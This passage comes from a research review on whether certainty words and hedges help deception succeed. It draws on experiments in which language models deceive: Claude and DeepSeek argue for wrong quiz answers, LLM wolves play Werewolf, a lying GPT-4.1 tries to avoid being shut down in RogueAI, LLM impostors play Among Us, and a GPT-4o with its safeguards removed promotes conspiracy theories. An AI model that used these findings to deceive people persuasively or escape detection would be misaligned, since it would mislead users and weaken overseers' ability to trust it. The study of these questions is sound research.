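| Boosters ("deeply") | −0.46 | −0.10 | +0.05 (−0.77 to 0.94) |
| Hedges ("perhaps") | −0.60 | +0.67 | −0.41 (−1.19 to 0.32) |

Only maximizers had an indirect effect whose interval excludes zero. This supports the view that confidence persuades, but only for the strongest words. Boosters had no detectable relation to compliance (*p* = .910, where *p* is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real relation), but the booster list has many false matches and may be too crude to detect one.

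The hedge result fits this view less well. Claude hedged less than the humans, but hedging was not associated with lower compliance. If words like "perhaps" weakened a message, *b* should be negative, but the estimate is slightly positive (*p* = .294). Based on its standard error, the plausible range is roughly −0.6 to +1.9 points for each extra hedge per 100 words. Hedging therefore seems unlikely to have greatly reduced compliance in these chats, although false matches could hide a moderate reduction.

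A second model included all three densities together with the number of words and the emotional tone of the messages. The indirect effect through maximizers was still 1.41 points out of a total effect of 7.93, or about 18% of Claude's advantage. The estimate for the number of words was much larger, at 4.84 points, but its interval ran from −1.42 to 10.89, so length could explain none of the advantage or more than all of it. Positive emotional tone also predicted compliance, but Claude's tone was no more positive than the humans', so tone could not explain why Claude did better.

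### How much the maximizer result can bear

The mediation model appears to mix truthful and deceptive arguments. Liu and colleagues averaged each quiz taker's compliance over all the questions. Their estimate that Claude wrote 622 more words than a human persuader fits a whole quiz but not one question, where the gap was about 56 words. The total effect of 7.93 points is also close to Claude's lead on all questions (7.61) and well below its lead on deceptive ones (10.31). If the model does mix the two, the result identifies a possible cue to persuasion in general, not to successful deception.

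The mixture of truthful and deceptive questions could produce the maximizer result by itself. Because the tags were random, some quiz takers met more truthful arguments than others, and they would comply more often because people accept right answers more readily. If persuaders also use maximizers such as "absolutely" more often when they are telling the truth, quizzes with more truthful questions would have both more maximizers and more compliance, even if those words had no effect on compliance. Repeating the analysis on the deceptive questions alone would remove this problem.

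The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. Claude wrote about 700 words in a ten-question quiz, so 0.15 extra maximizers per 100 words comes to roughly one extra word per quiz. The estimated effect of that word is 1.53 points of compliance, or about 0.15 of an answer out of ten, so adding one "totally" would change one answer in about 15% of quizzes. A whole deceptive chat with Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points compared with the solo group. One word is unlikely to have a tenth of the effect of a whole conversation, so maximizers probably accompany something else that persuades. Liu and colleagues also say that maximizer density may stand in for features they did not measure.

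Nobody assigned the wording at random, and without random assignment a mediation model needs strong assumptions. Claude's prompt included an instruction to adapt its style to its partner's tone, so a partner who already agrees strongly may draw emphatic replies from it, in which case agreement causes the emphasis. In a chat about who painted *The Scream*, for example, the quiz taker wrote "Absolutely The Scream, yes" after Claude's first message. The prompt also included an instruction to leave out disclaimers, so Claude's low rate of hedging may partly reflect its instructions and not its own way of arguing.

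### DeepSeek used more maximizers and persuaded less

Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 559 new participants and DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. This study had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study on the trivia and illusion questions that both studies used. They did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the one with Claude.

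On these shared questions, deceptive compliance was 34.73% for DeepSeek, 28.23% for humans and 40.00% for Claude. The difference between DeepSeek and humans was statistically significant, but the difference between DeepSeek and Claude could be chance (*p* = .058). When truthful arguments were included, compliance was 62.55% for DeepSeek, 59.34% for humans and 67.18% for Claude. DeepSeek's combined rate was clearly lower than Claude's but not clearly higher than that of humans.

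Yet DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude did. If these words were the main source of a model's persuasive power, DeepSeek should have done better. Confident wording may still have helped DeepSeek, but less than its weaknesses elsewhere hurt it. The follow-up mediation model gives some support for this, with indirect effects of +1.61 points for maximizers and +0.96 for boosters, and a direct effect of −4.58 for everything unmeasured.

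However, that split deserves little weight. The published total effect of DeepSeek is −0.75 points, whereas the simple difference in compliance on the same kinds of questions is +3.21. Because the signs are opposite, the statistical model is a poor guide to where DeepSeek's advantage came from. Boosters are also significant for DeepSeek but irrelevant for Claude, an inconsistency that may come from the crude word list.

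### Confidence after a receiver catches a lie

The confidence heuristic should fail once a receiver learns that a confident sender is unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on human advisers, where confident speakers began with more credibility but could lose that advantage when their claims proved false. Something similar could have happened in the quiz, since each quiz taker kept the same partner for ten questions and received both truthful and deceptive arguments.

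Compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. DeepSeek's fell by 1.29 points per question. Compliance with either model's truthful arguments did not decline significantly, and neither did compliance with human persuaders, whether truthful or deceptive. People apparently did not just tire of the models, because they would then have resisted the truthful arguments too.

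Liu and colleagues also counted cases in which a quiz taker seemed to have detected the deception, staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a case, overall compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. If the drops occurred only because knowledgeable people are more likely to catch a lie and harder to persuade afterwards, compliance with human persuaders should have dropped too.

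Confident wording could explain the difference between models and humans, since a sender who said "totally" has less excuse for being wrong than one who said "maybe". Repetitive phrases and rhetorical habits could also explain it, because quiz takers may have learned to recognise a sales pitch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted these in each persuader's chats and found an average of 5.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.74 for DeepSeek and 3.12 for humans. Knowing that the partner was a machine could matter too, since 91% of Claude's partners correctly identified it as an AI. But about half of those with a human partner also believed they were talking to an AI, and they complied no less than the rest, so that belief probably matters less than how the models wrote.

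Confident wording is therefore most useful to a deceiver in a single encounter. In a longer exchange, its value depends on how often the receiver can spot a false claim.

### Experiments that change the tone

Randomising the tone deals with the main weakness of the quiz data. The experimenter writes the same answer in several tones and randomly assigns which one each receiver sees, so the wording cannot depend on the quality of the argument or the receiver's mood.

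In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate a factual claim or an opinion from 0 to 100, read an AI response to it, and then rate it again. A language model had rewritten each response in three tones without changing its content. The hedged version used phrases such as "I'm not sure", the definite version used phrases such as "Undoubtedly", and the neutral version used neither. Every participant saw all three tones on different claims.

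Removing hedges made the AI more persuasive, but adding certainty words brought no further gain. People moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a definite one. Compared with hedged responses, neutral ones also made people more likely to switch sides, but definite ones did not. Hedged responses moved people away from the AI's position more often, in 553 trials compared with 429 for neutral responses and 425 for definite ones, out of about 2,400 trials with each tone.

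Tone also mattered more to people whose first opinion was weak. This fits the confidence heuristic, which should most influence receivers who know little themselves. However, every response to a factual claim was correct, and opinions have no correct answer, so Wu and colleagues did not test false answers. A receiver who half remembers the truth might react differently to "undoubtedly" when the statement it introduces is false.

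The best support for this view comes from research on hedged false answers. According to Wu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced people's overreliance on incorrect AI answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined hedges on 36 wrong turns by an AI partner. People accepted 59% of these turns without a hedge and 34% with one. With hedges, people's ratings of the AI's confidence fell by 50 points and their estimates of its correctness by 17.

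This effect is useful in an honest system, but a deceiver would avoid it by omitting hedges. The estimate also comes from few turns, and from a version in which hedges appeared only on wrong turns. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it did so on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors then fell by 15.8 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = .22).

These results seem to clash with the quiz, where hedges had no clear relation to compliance. The kind of hedge may explain part of the difference. "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer puts the whole answer in doubt, but in the quiz every "about", "should" and "would" counted as a hedge. People may well react to a clear admission of doubt and ignore a passing "would".

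### Less suspicion without more agreement

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one image with a description of a social situation, an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or described something that was not there. Half of the judgments disagreed with the label in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, regardless of whether the explanation was sound or the judgment matched the label. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

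| Response | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the reasoning contained an error | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but no more likely to agree. On the four measures of success, it helped the message avoid suspicion but did not increase belief in its claim. This supports the view less than the drop in reported errors might suggest.

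The two results are compatible, because a confident tone might help a few false claims go unnoticed without detectably changing average agreement. The confident tone lowered error reports by 6.5 percentage points compared with the neutral tone. Among participants who saw a flawed explanation, those who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 on average on the seven-point scale, and those who caught it at 3.30. If missing the error raised agreement by the full 0.78 points, the confident tone would raise average agreement by only about 0.05, too little for a study of this size to detect.

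The shares of error reports in the table appear to include reports on sound explanations, because 39% to 69% of participants reported an error in the flawed ones, depending on the type. In sound explanations, 15.5% of participants reported an error, which is a false alarm. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors of any kind, without making real errors harder to see. Moral judgments are also a difficult test of deception, because an "incorrect" judgment here means one that differs from a benchmark label, and participants could reasonably disagree with the label.

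Park and colleagues also gave the flawed explanations to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like the human participants, the models found contradictions and invented details more easily than missing steps. But the researchers compared types of error, not tone, so their results don't show whether models are less likely to question a confident message, as the confidence heuristic would have to predict for games between models.

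Asking a model to be more persuasive changes much more than its certainty words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. The model was right roughly 70% of the time, so participants saw both correct and incorrect predictions. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, then made their own choice.

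Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. Exploratory results suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, which would help a deceiver. Confident wording may not be the only cause of these effects, because the extreme version also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and even a neutral explanation gives a receiver reasons that a bare prediction lacks. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had more chance than most receivers to notice when a persuasive explanation had misled them.

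## The case that wording marks the deceiver's role more than the success

A sender in the urn game might write "definitely" because somebody told it to argue for B, because the receiver has just accused it of lying, or because its model uses the word often. None of these causes depends on whether the receiver then chooses B. If these causes explain most of the variation in wording, hedges and certainty words could help an observer guess a sender's task or model without helping to predict which deceptions succeed.

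Research on people has not even settled which words go with lying. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the evidence and found that liars came across as more uncertain than people telling the truth. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled computer word-count studies and found that liars expressed no more uncertainty than truth-tellers. The two results may be compatible, since a speaker can sound unsure without using any of the hedges the computer counts.

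The cues that make people suspicious can also differ from what liars do, as with delayed answers in the interview study by Levitan's group. So a word that liars favour may not affect what listeners believe.

### Ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers

The Chinese Werewolf games that Cui and colleagues analysed provide the most detailed evidence for this view. Twelve language models played 150 games and made 5,404 public speeches. In each 12-player game, three ordinary wolves and a "wolf king" knew one another and secretly chose somebody to kill each night. They played against four ordinary villagers, who had no special information, and four players with special powers, such as the seer, who learned one player's side each night. During the day, the players spoke in turn and voted on whom to exile.

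Special roles create a problem for any study of wording. A seer has inspections to report, so seers talk differently from villagers even though both are on the honest side. Comparing all the wolves with all their opponents would mix the effect of being a wolf with the effect of such duties. Cui and colleagues therefore left out the special roles and the wolf king, and compared 1,394 speeches by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. For each kind of word, they fitted this equation:

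score = baseline for the model + β × wolf + λ × length

Here *wolf* is 1 for a wolf's speech and 0 for a villager's, so the coefficient β is how many more matches per 100 words a wolf's speech has than a villager's when the same model writes both at the same length. The table gives β for five kinds of word. The study lists uncertainty and hedging separately, but both fit the broad meaning of "hedge" used here. The last column is explained below.

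| Kind of word | Wolf minus villager (β) | 95% interval | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.074 | 0.020 to 0.128 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 | 0.031 to 0.113 | 0.51 |
| Hedging | +0.059 | 0.025 to 0.093 | 0.51 |
| Emotional emphasis | +0.139 | 0.108 to 0.169 | 0.57 |
| Aggression | −0.122 | −0.176 to −0.068 | 0.44 |

Wolves used both more certainty words and more hedges than villagers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deceivers simply choose to sound sure, or that they reveal themselves by sounding unsure.

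The differences are also tiny. A coefficient of +0.074 means one extra certainty match in about 1,350 words. The game platform cut speeches off at 240 characters, so even if every Chinese character were a separate word, a wolf would use at most one extra certainty word every five or six speeches.

### What an AUC of 0.52 means

The overlap between the two roles is easier to see by comparing speeches in pairs. Take every possible pair of one wolf speech and one villager speech. The *rank-biserial correlation*, *r*, is the share of pairs in which the wolf's speech has the higher score minus the share in which the villager's does. It converts directly into the *area under the curve*, or AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

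AUC = (1 + *r*) / 2

An AUC of 1 means the wolf's speech always has the higher score, and 0.5 means the score does not separate the roles. For certainty words, *r* is 0.042, which gives an AUC of 0.521.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of speeches, the wolf's has more certainty words 321 times, the villager's has more 279 times, and they tie 400 times. Then *r* is the difference between the first two counts, 42 in 1,000. Someone who always guessed that the speech with more certainty words was the wolf's, and tossed a coin for ties, would be right about 521 times, compared with about 500 if they tossed a coin for every pair.

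Unlike the coefficients, these AUCs do not adjust for model or length, but they support the same conclusion. Certainty words alone would barely help a villager identify the wolves.

Emotional emphasis separates the roles best, with an AUC of 0.57, but that result depends on one keyword, *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a judgment about evidence rather than an outburst. Another used it as part of a negated hedge meaning "does not really support". Cui and colleagues deleted keywords one at a time only from the emotional list, so the certainty and hedging results could also depend on single words.

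### Other things the wording reveals

Three Chinese-speaking raters, who did not know the players' roles, scored 392 of the speeches from 0 to 3 on several qualities, including "certainty projection", which means making confident claims with little basis. Wolves scored 0.048 lower than villagers on this quality, with an interval from −0.125 to +0.030, so the raters found no reliable difference. A word count does not measure whether a confident claim has any support, which may be why the two measures gave different results. Cui and colleagues added certainty projection after earlier results had suggested that it did not separate the roles, so this is not an independent test.

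The raters did find that, when defending themselves, wolves over-explained more than other players (+0.417), tried harder to appear trustworthy (+0.318) and talked more about themselves (+0.256). A player with something to hide has a reason to do all three, whether or not anyone is convinced.

Role also affects wording among honest players. Cui and colleagues trained a text classifier, a program that learns to sort speeches by patterns of characters, and it distinguished wolves and wolf kings from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same method distinguished seers and other special players on the honest side from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. High accuracy at spotting wolves therefore does not mean that the classifier has learned to detect deception. Both figures are probably too high, because speeches from one game could appear in both the training and the test data.

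The model that writes the speech matters as well. When Cui and colleagues trained classifiers on one model's speeches at a time, the classifiers spotted wolves with 95.9% accuracy on those same speeches and 52.7% on other models' speeches, which is close to guessing. Some of that drop is due to testing the classifiers on speeches they had already seen, which inflates accuracy. But a pattern that held for all wolves should have carried over better.

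Five language models also tried to identify wolves from single speeches, after seeing two labelled examples of each role by the same model. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, so a whole speech is a better guide to role than its certainty words alone. Cui and colleagues compared the wolf speeches that one of these judges caught with those it mistook for honest ones, and found that the missed speeches contained more aggressive words. Since ordinary wolves are generally less aggressive than villagers, a wolf who attacks other players may sound more like a villager. Aggression is close to a cue to success here, because the comparison is between deceivers who passed and deceivers who did not. But the judge was not a player, and the finding is about aggression, not certainty or hedging.

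### Changing the role and nothing else in the game

In real games, wolves and villagers face different situations, which could explain differences in their speech. To remove this difference in situation, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments when a villager was about to speak and gave six models up to eight of the preceding public speeches. Each model wrote the next speech three times: as an ordinary villager speaking normally, as a wolf who wants to speak like a villager, and as a wolf who needs to avoid suspicion. The table shows how the two wolf versions differed from the villager version, in matches per 100 words.

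| Kind of word | Wolf speaking like a villager | Wolf avoiding suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.164 | +0.178 |
| Uncertainty | +0.053 | +0.049 |
| Hedging | +0.098 | +0.065 |

All six intervals exclude zero. The prompt named no fellow wolves and described no night-time killing, so the models had nothing to hide except their role. Nobody voted on the speeches, so success cannot have affected their wording. A sentence about the speaker's role was enough to increase both certainty words and hedges.

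The experiment changed the assigned identity together with the instruction about how to speak, so it cannot separate their effects. A blunt reminder such as "your true identity is an ordinary wolf" may also affect wording more than the role does in a long game. That would explain why certainty words increased more than twice as much in the experiment as in the real games.

### Which wolves survived and won

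Comparisons near the end of the same paper support the opposite view. Cui and colleagues compared wolves with different outcomes, this time including the wolf kings. Wolves who left the game early used 0.152 fewer certainty words per 100 words than wolves who survived the first round (interval −0.249 to −0.055). Wolves on winning teams used 0.121 fewer uncertainty words than wolves on losing teams (−0.193 to −0.053).

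Both differences are larger than those between wolves and villagers. Taken at face value, they suggest that wording is more closely related to how well a wolf fares than to whether a player is a wolf, and that wolves who sound more certain tend to do better.

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. The paper lists five significant comparisons out of a possible 24 (12 kinds of word and two outcomes), and chance alone would produce about one.

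Other explanations are harder to dismiss. The differences between groups are not adjusted for which model was playing, so a model that plays well and rarely hedges could produce them even if its wording fooled nobody. A losing team also has more to be unsure about. The speeches include players' last words after they are voted into exile, so some of the doubt in the eliminated wolves' speeches may result from elimination. In later rounds, only the surviving wolves are left to speak.

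These comparisons still weaken any claim that certainty words and hedges are unrelated to success in Werewolf. The evidence that roles change wording comes from a controlled experiment, while the evidence on outcomes is observational. But no result in the study shows that wording is unrelated to outcomes.

### Two suspects and one human detective

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell which of two language models was lying. Visitors to a science festival in Italy played detective and questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime, such as an insulting email sent from the festival's own account. One copy was told to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. The visitor could ask each copy up to four questions, then chose one to shut down. The deceptive copy succeeded if the visitor shut down the honest one, which counts as escaping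 suspicion among the four measures of success.

In 415 completed sessions, visitors identified the liar 235 times, or 56.6%. The liar escaped in the other 180 sessions.

The liar worded its answers differently from the honest copy. Candussio and colleagues searched the answers for 19 Italian hedges, such as *forse* ("perhaps"), and found an average of 0.36 per deceptive answer and 0.19 per truthful one. Deceptive answers were also slightly shorter, so they contained roughly twice as many hedges per 100 words (about 0.51, compared with 0.25). The liar also asked the detective a question three times as often as the honest copy did.

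The count has some of the faults described earlier. The program matched strings of letters instead of whole words, so *penso* ("I think") would also match inside *compenso* ("payment"). *Non ricordo esattamente* ("I don't remember exactly") would count twice because *non ricordo* is also on the list. These faults could inflate the difference but probably do not explain all of it. Deceptive answers were also more likely to contain at least one hedge (29.8% against 16.6%), and double counting does not affect this measure.

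The instructions may account for more of the evasive wording. In the email case, the liar had instructions to "divert" if the detective asked how it had sent the message, while the honest copy had instructions to explain anything it left out. So the evasive wording partly reflects each copy's task, as the role view predicts.

Candussio and colleagues fed four features of the answers (length, hedges, question marks and ellipses) into a simple statistical model. The model identified the liar in 75.6% of sessions, while the visitors did so in 56.6%. Picking the copy that used fewer words identified the liar 60.8% of the time. They conclude that the visitors seem not to have used the most informative signal.

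That conclusion goes further than the two percentages can support. Suppose that some visitors chose exactly as the statistical model would, and were right 75.6% of the time, while the rest guessed and were right half the time. The overall accuracy would be 56.6% if about a quarter of the visitors followed the model:

0.26 × 75.6% + 0.74 × 50% ≈ 56.6%

The low score is therefore consistent with everyone ignoring hedges, but also with a substantial minority relying on them. Comparing the liar's hedges in the 180 sessions where it escaped with those in the 235 where it did not would distinguish these possibilities. If hedging gives liars away to human listeners, the liars who escaped should have hedged less. Candussio and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their results show that hedging is a cue to deception in this game, but not whether it also predicts if the deception will succeed.

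Visitors' accuracy varied with the questions they asked. Those who accused a suspect directly were right in 50.6% of sessions, against 60.2% for those who did not. Those who asked about specific facts of the case, such as timestamps, were right 52.8% of the time, against 59.5% for those who did not. Accuracy was lowest, at 46.7%, in a story where the liar also had to impersonate a superhero, though the differences between the three stories could be due to chance (*p* = .14). Visitors chose their own questions, so these figures don't show that accusing a liar helps it escape. However, a direct accusation does give the liar a chance to make a convincing denial.

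### Answers that a model defends but does not believe

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, looked at a mismatch within the sender. After each answer, they asked the model for two ratings. *Belief* was how likely the answer was to be correct, and *commitment* was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Each rating had ten steps, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The gap between the two is

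Γ = *c* − *b*

where *c* is commitment and *b* is belief. A positive gap means that the model claims it could defend the answer more firmly than it believes it.

The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on three sets of scenarios. Another model read each answer and the reasoning behind it, and flagged the deceptive ones. When the prompt asked for a false answer, average belief in the deceptive answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, and commitment from 0.21 to 0.52. Asking for maximum certainty raised commitment much further. On one set of scenarios, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.08.

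The gap also appeared when the scenario put the model under pressure but nobody had asked for a false answer. For Qwen and GLM, the gap was positive in deceptive answers (+0.03 to +0.31) and negative in the others (−0.17 to almost 0). GPT-OSS produced too few deceptive answers of this kind for a reliable comparison.

Under the same instructions, commitment was 0.02 to 0.18 lower in Qwen's and GLM's deceptive answers than in their other answers, and belief fell further. These results therefore don't mean that models defend lies more firmly than truths. Commitment also rose and fell with the prompt, often with little change in belief, which fits the view that apparent confidence comes from the task.

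Commitment is a rating the model gives itself, not a measure of wording, and the message may contain no certainty words. Asad and colleagues had people judge how confident 231 answers sounded. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.32 with the model's commitment, so commitment accounts for about a tenth of the variation in their judgments. On a ten-point scale, the readers rated answers they considered deceptive as sounding slightly less confident (7.44) than answers they considered honest (7.85).

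A test with readers favours the confidence view instead. Readers saw two deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. Leaving out ties, they chose the answer with the higher commitment 37 times out of 47, far more often than the roughly even split expected if commitment were unrelated to persuasion.

It is less clear that confidence caused these choices. One answer in each pair came from the ordinary version of Qwen, and the other from a version the researchers had trained to prefer unethical options. The answers could also differ in length, argument or detail, and readers may have responded to any of these. The readers also predicted their own reactions, which is weaker evidence than a changed belief or choice. Even so, a defender of the role view has to explain this result, and the sender's instructions alone do not explain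 it.

### Deception and victory in Among Us

Two studies compared deceptive talk directly with game results. Both used text versions of *Among Us*, in which crewmates do tasks on a map while one or more hidden impostors kill them. When a player reports a body, the survivors meet and vote on whom to eject. Impostors win when they equal the crewmates in number. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor.

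In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2 played every part. A Gemini model sorted deceptive statements into *falsification* (stating something false), *concealment* (leaving out a relevant fact) and *equivocation* (vague or noncommittal language that misleads). Equivocation is the closest to hedging. One of their examples is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

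Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements and falsification 2.2%. Milkowski and Weninger tested whether the number of each kind in a game predicted who won. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means an extra statement leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

| Kind of deception | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.82 | .33 |
| Concealment | 0.96 | .91 |
| Equivocation | 1.00 | .82 |

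Falsification was associated with losing and equivocation made no apparent difference, but none of the three results is distinguishable from chance. The direction of the falsification result is also unclear, because the text describes the analysis as predicting impostor victory, while a related chart sorts the games by whether the crewmates won. If a win here means a crewmate win, the falsification trend would favour the impostors.

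These figures don't rule out an effect of vague language. Each game had about 32 usable statements, so an effect too small to see in a single statement could add up over a game. The published coefficient for equivocation, 0.00, is rounded to two decimal places and has no interval, so its precision is unclear. Gemini also judged each statement's function instead of counting hedges, so it could label a plain denial as vague and a hedged lie as false.

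Equivocation rose with the number of ejections in a game, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive when they are under suspicion. But some of the correlation follows from the game's rules. Every ejection requires a meeting, and each surviving player speaks three times in every meeting, so games with more ejections have more statements of every kind. Measuring equivocation per statement would better test whether suspicion makes players vaguer.

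In *Among Them*, Idziejczak and colleagues (2025) ran 640 games between eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each game had four crewmates and one impostor. A Gemini model tagged the players' sentences for 25 persuasion techniques, such as vagueness, exaggeration and appeals to logic. It applied 23,571 tags, covering 22 of the 25 techniques. Its agreement with human taggers was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

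Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often, with a statistically clear correlation of −0.237. Players whose models produced more text overall also won slightly less often (−0.070), but the amount of text includes what the models wrote while planning their moves, so it does not measure the length of their messages.

The negative correlation may come partly from roles, because it pools crewmates, who won 60.6% of the games, with impostors, who won 39.4%. If impostors used more persuasive phrases because they had more to explain away, those phrases would correlate with losing even if they had no effect on other players. Players under suspicion may also have tried harder to persuade because they were already close to ejection.

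The two Claude models used 20% more persuasive phrases than the other families, yet Claude won more games than any other family, so the overall correlation cannot mean simply that the most persuasive models lose. The study is only indirect evidence about certainty words and hedges, because Idziejczak and colleagues counted persuasive techniques instead and did not report how each technique related to winning.

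These games suggest that receivers can overlook wording altogether. In 31 games, the impostor gave itself away in the discussion by writing that it was the impostor or that it had only pretended to do a task. Crewmates directly noticed this in only eight of those games, so they may well overlook a hedge such as "perhaps" too.

### A weak average can hide a strong effect

One could reasonably object that confident wording might help deceivers in some situations and hurt them in others, so a study that combined the situations would find no effect. The invented figures below illustrate this for the urn game. Half the receivers have never drawn a ball, and half have already drawn several from each urn.

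| Receiver's experience | Chose B after "perhaps B" | Chose B after "definitely B" |
|---|---|---|
| No draws yet | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Several draws from each urn | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All receivers | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

In this example, "definitely" changes the choice of one receiver in five, but the totals show no effect. Something similar could happen in longer exchanges such as the quiz experiment, where a confident sentence might work early but fail once the receiver has caught a lie.

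Models also differed widely in the Werewolf data. By the later rounds, Gemini 3 Flash's wolves used 0.508 more emotional words per 100 words than the average villager across all models, while DeepSeek V3.2's wolves used 0.068 fewer. Some of this difference is each model's usual style, because the villager average pools all the models, but the average for all wolves still describes neither model well.

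The reply is strongest against the two Among Us studies, which reduce all the talk in a game to a few totals and compare them with a distant result. The models in those games all date from 2024, and receivers that miss an open confession may be poor evidence of how more capable ones would react to tone. The reply is weaker against the prompt experiment in Werewolf, because a hidden effect on listeners would not change the finding that the assigned role affects the speaker's words.

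Anyone who claims that confident wording helps deceivers in a particular situation also has to name that situation before looking at the results. With a dozen models, two roles and several stages of a game, there will almost always be some combination in which the confident deceivers did well.

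## The case that claims and evidence, including stated odds, do the work

On a third view of deception success, receivers respond mainly to what a message claims and the evidence it offers, even if the sender invented that evidence. Hedges and certainty words should therefore matter little once the content is fixed. "B is definitely the better urn" and "I think B is the better urn" make the same recommendation, so they should persuade about equally well. Adding "B paid out in 14 of its last 20 draws" should persuade more, because it gives the receiver a reason to follow the recommendation. Stated odds also count as content on this view, because "B pays 70% of the time" is a claim about the urn that is either true or false.

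### Information density

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in experiments with 19 language models that argued for positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation. The researchers prompted the models with randomly assigned persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving facts and evidence. Prompting for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.34 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

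The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. It is a count per conversation, unlike the word densities above, which are per 100 words. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76 and a very wide interval (0.05 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Across all the conditions in the experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

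When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the prompt that asked for facts, compared with 78% with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive (−0.73 points, *p* = .157). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication helps persuasion.

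In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. They report that the AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over debaters given extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

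Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped persuade people too. Participants were also poor at spotting the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

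In the quiz experiment, maximizers such as "completely" seemed to account for part of Claude's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked this explanation. In their study, the AI systems used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three left the AI advantage as large as before. This seriously weakens the case that certainty words explain AI persuasion, though a maximizer could still help one AI message do better than another.

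Both sets of experiments measured opinions about policy, which are not simply true or false. They show how false claims can help to persuade, but changing someone's opinion about a tax is not, strictly speaking, successful deception.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the strict sense. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so a model that raised belief had usually created or strengthened a false belief.

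The table gives the average change in belief.

| Experiment and model | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
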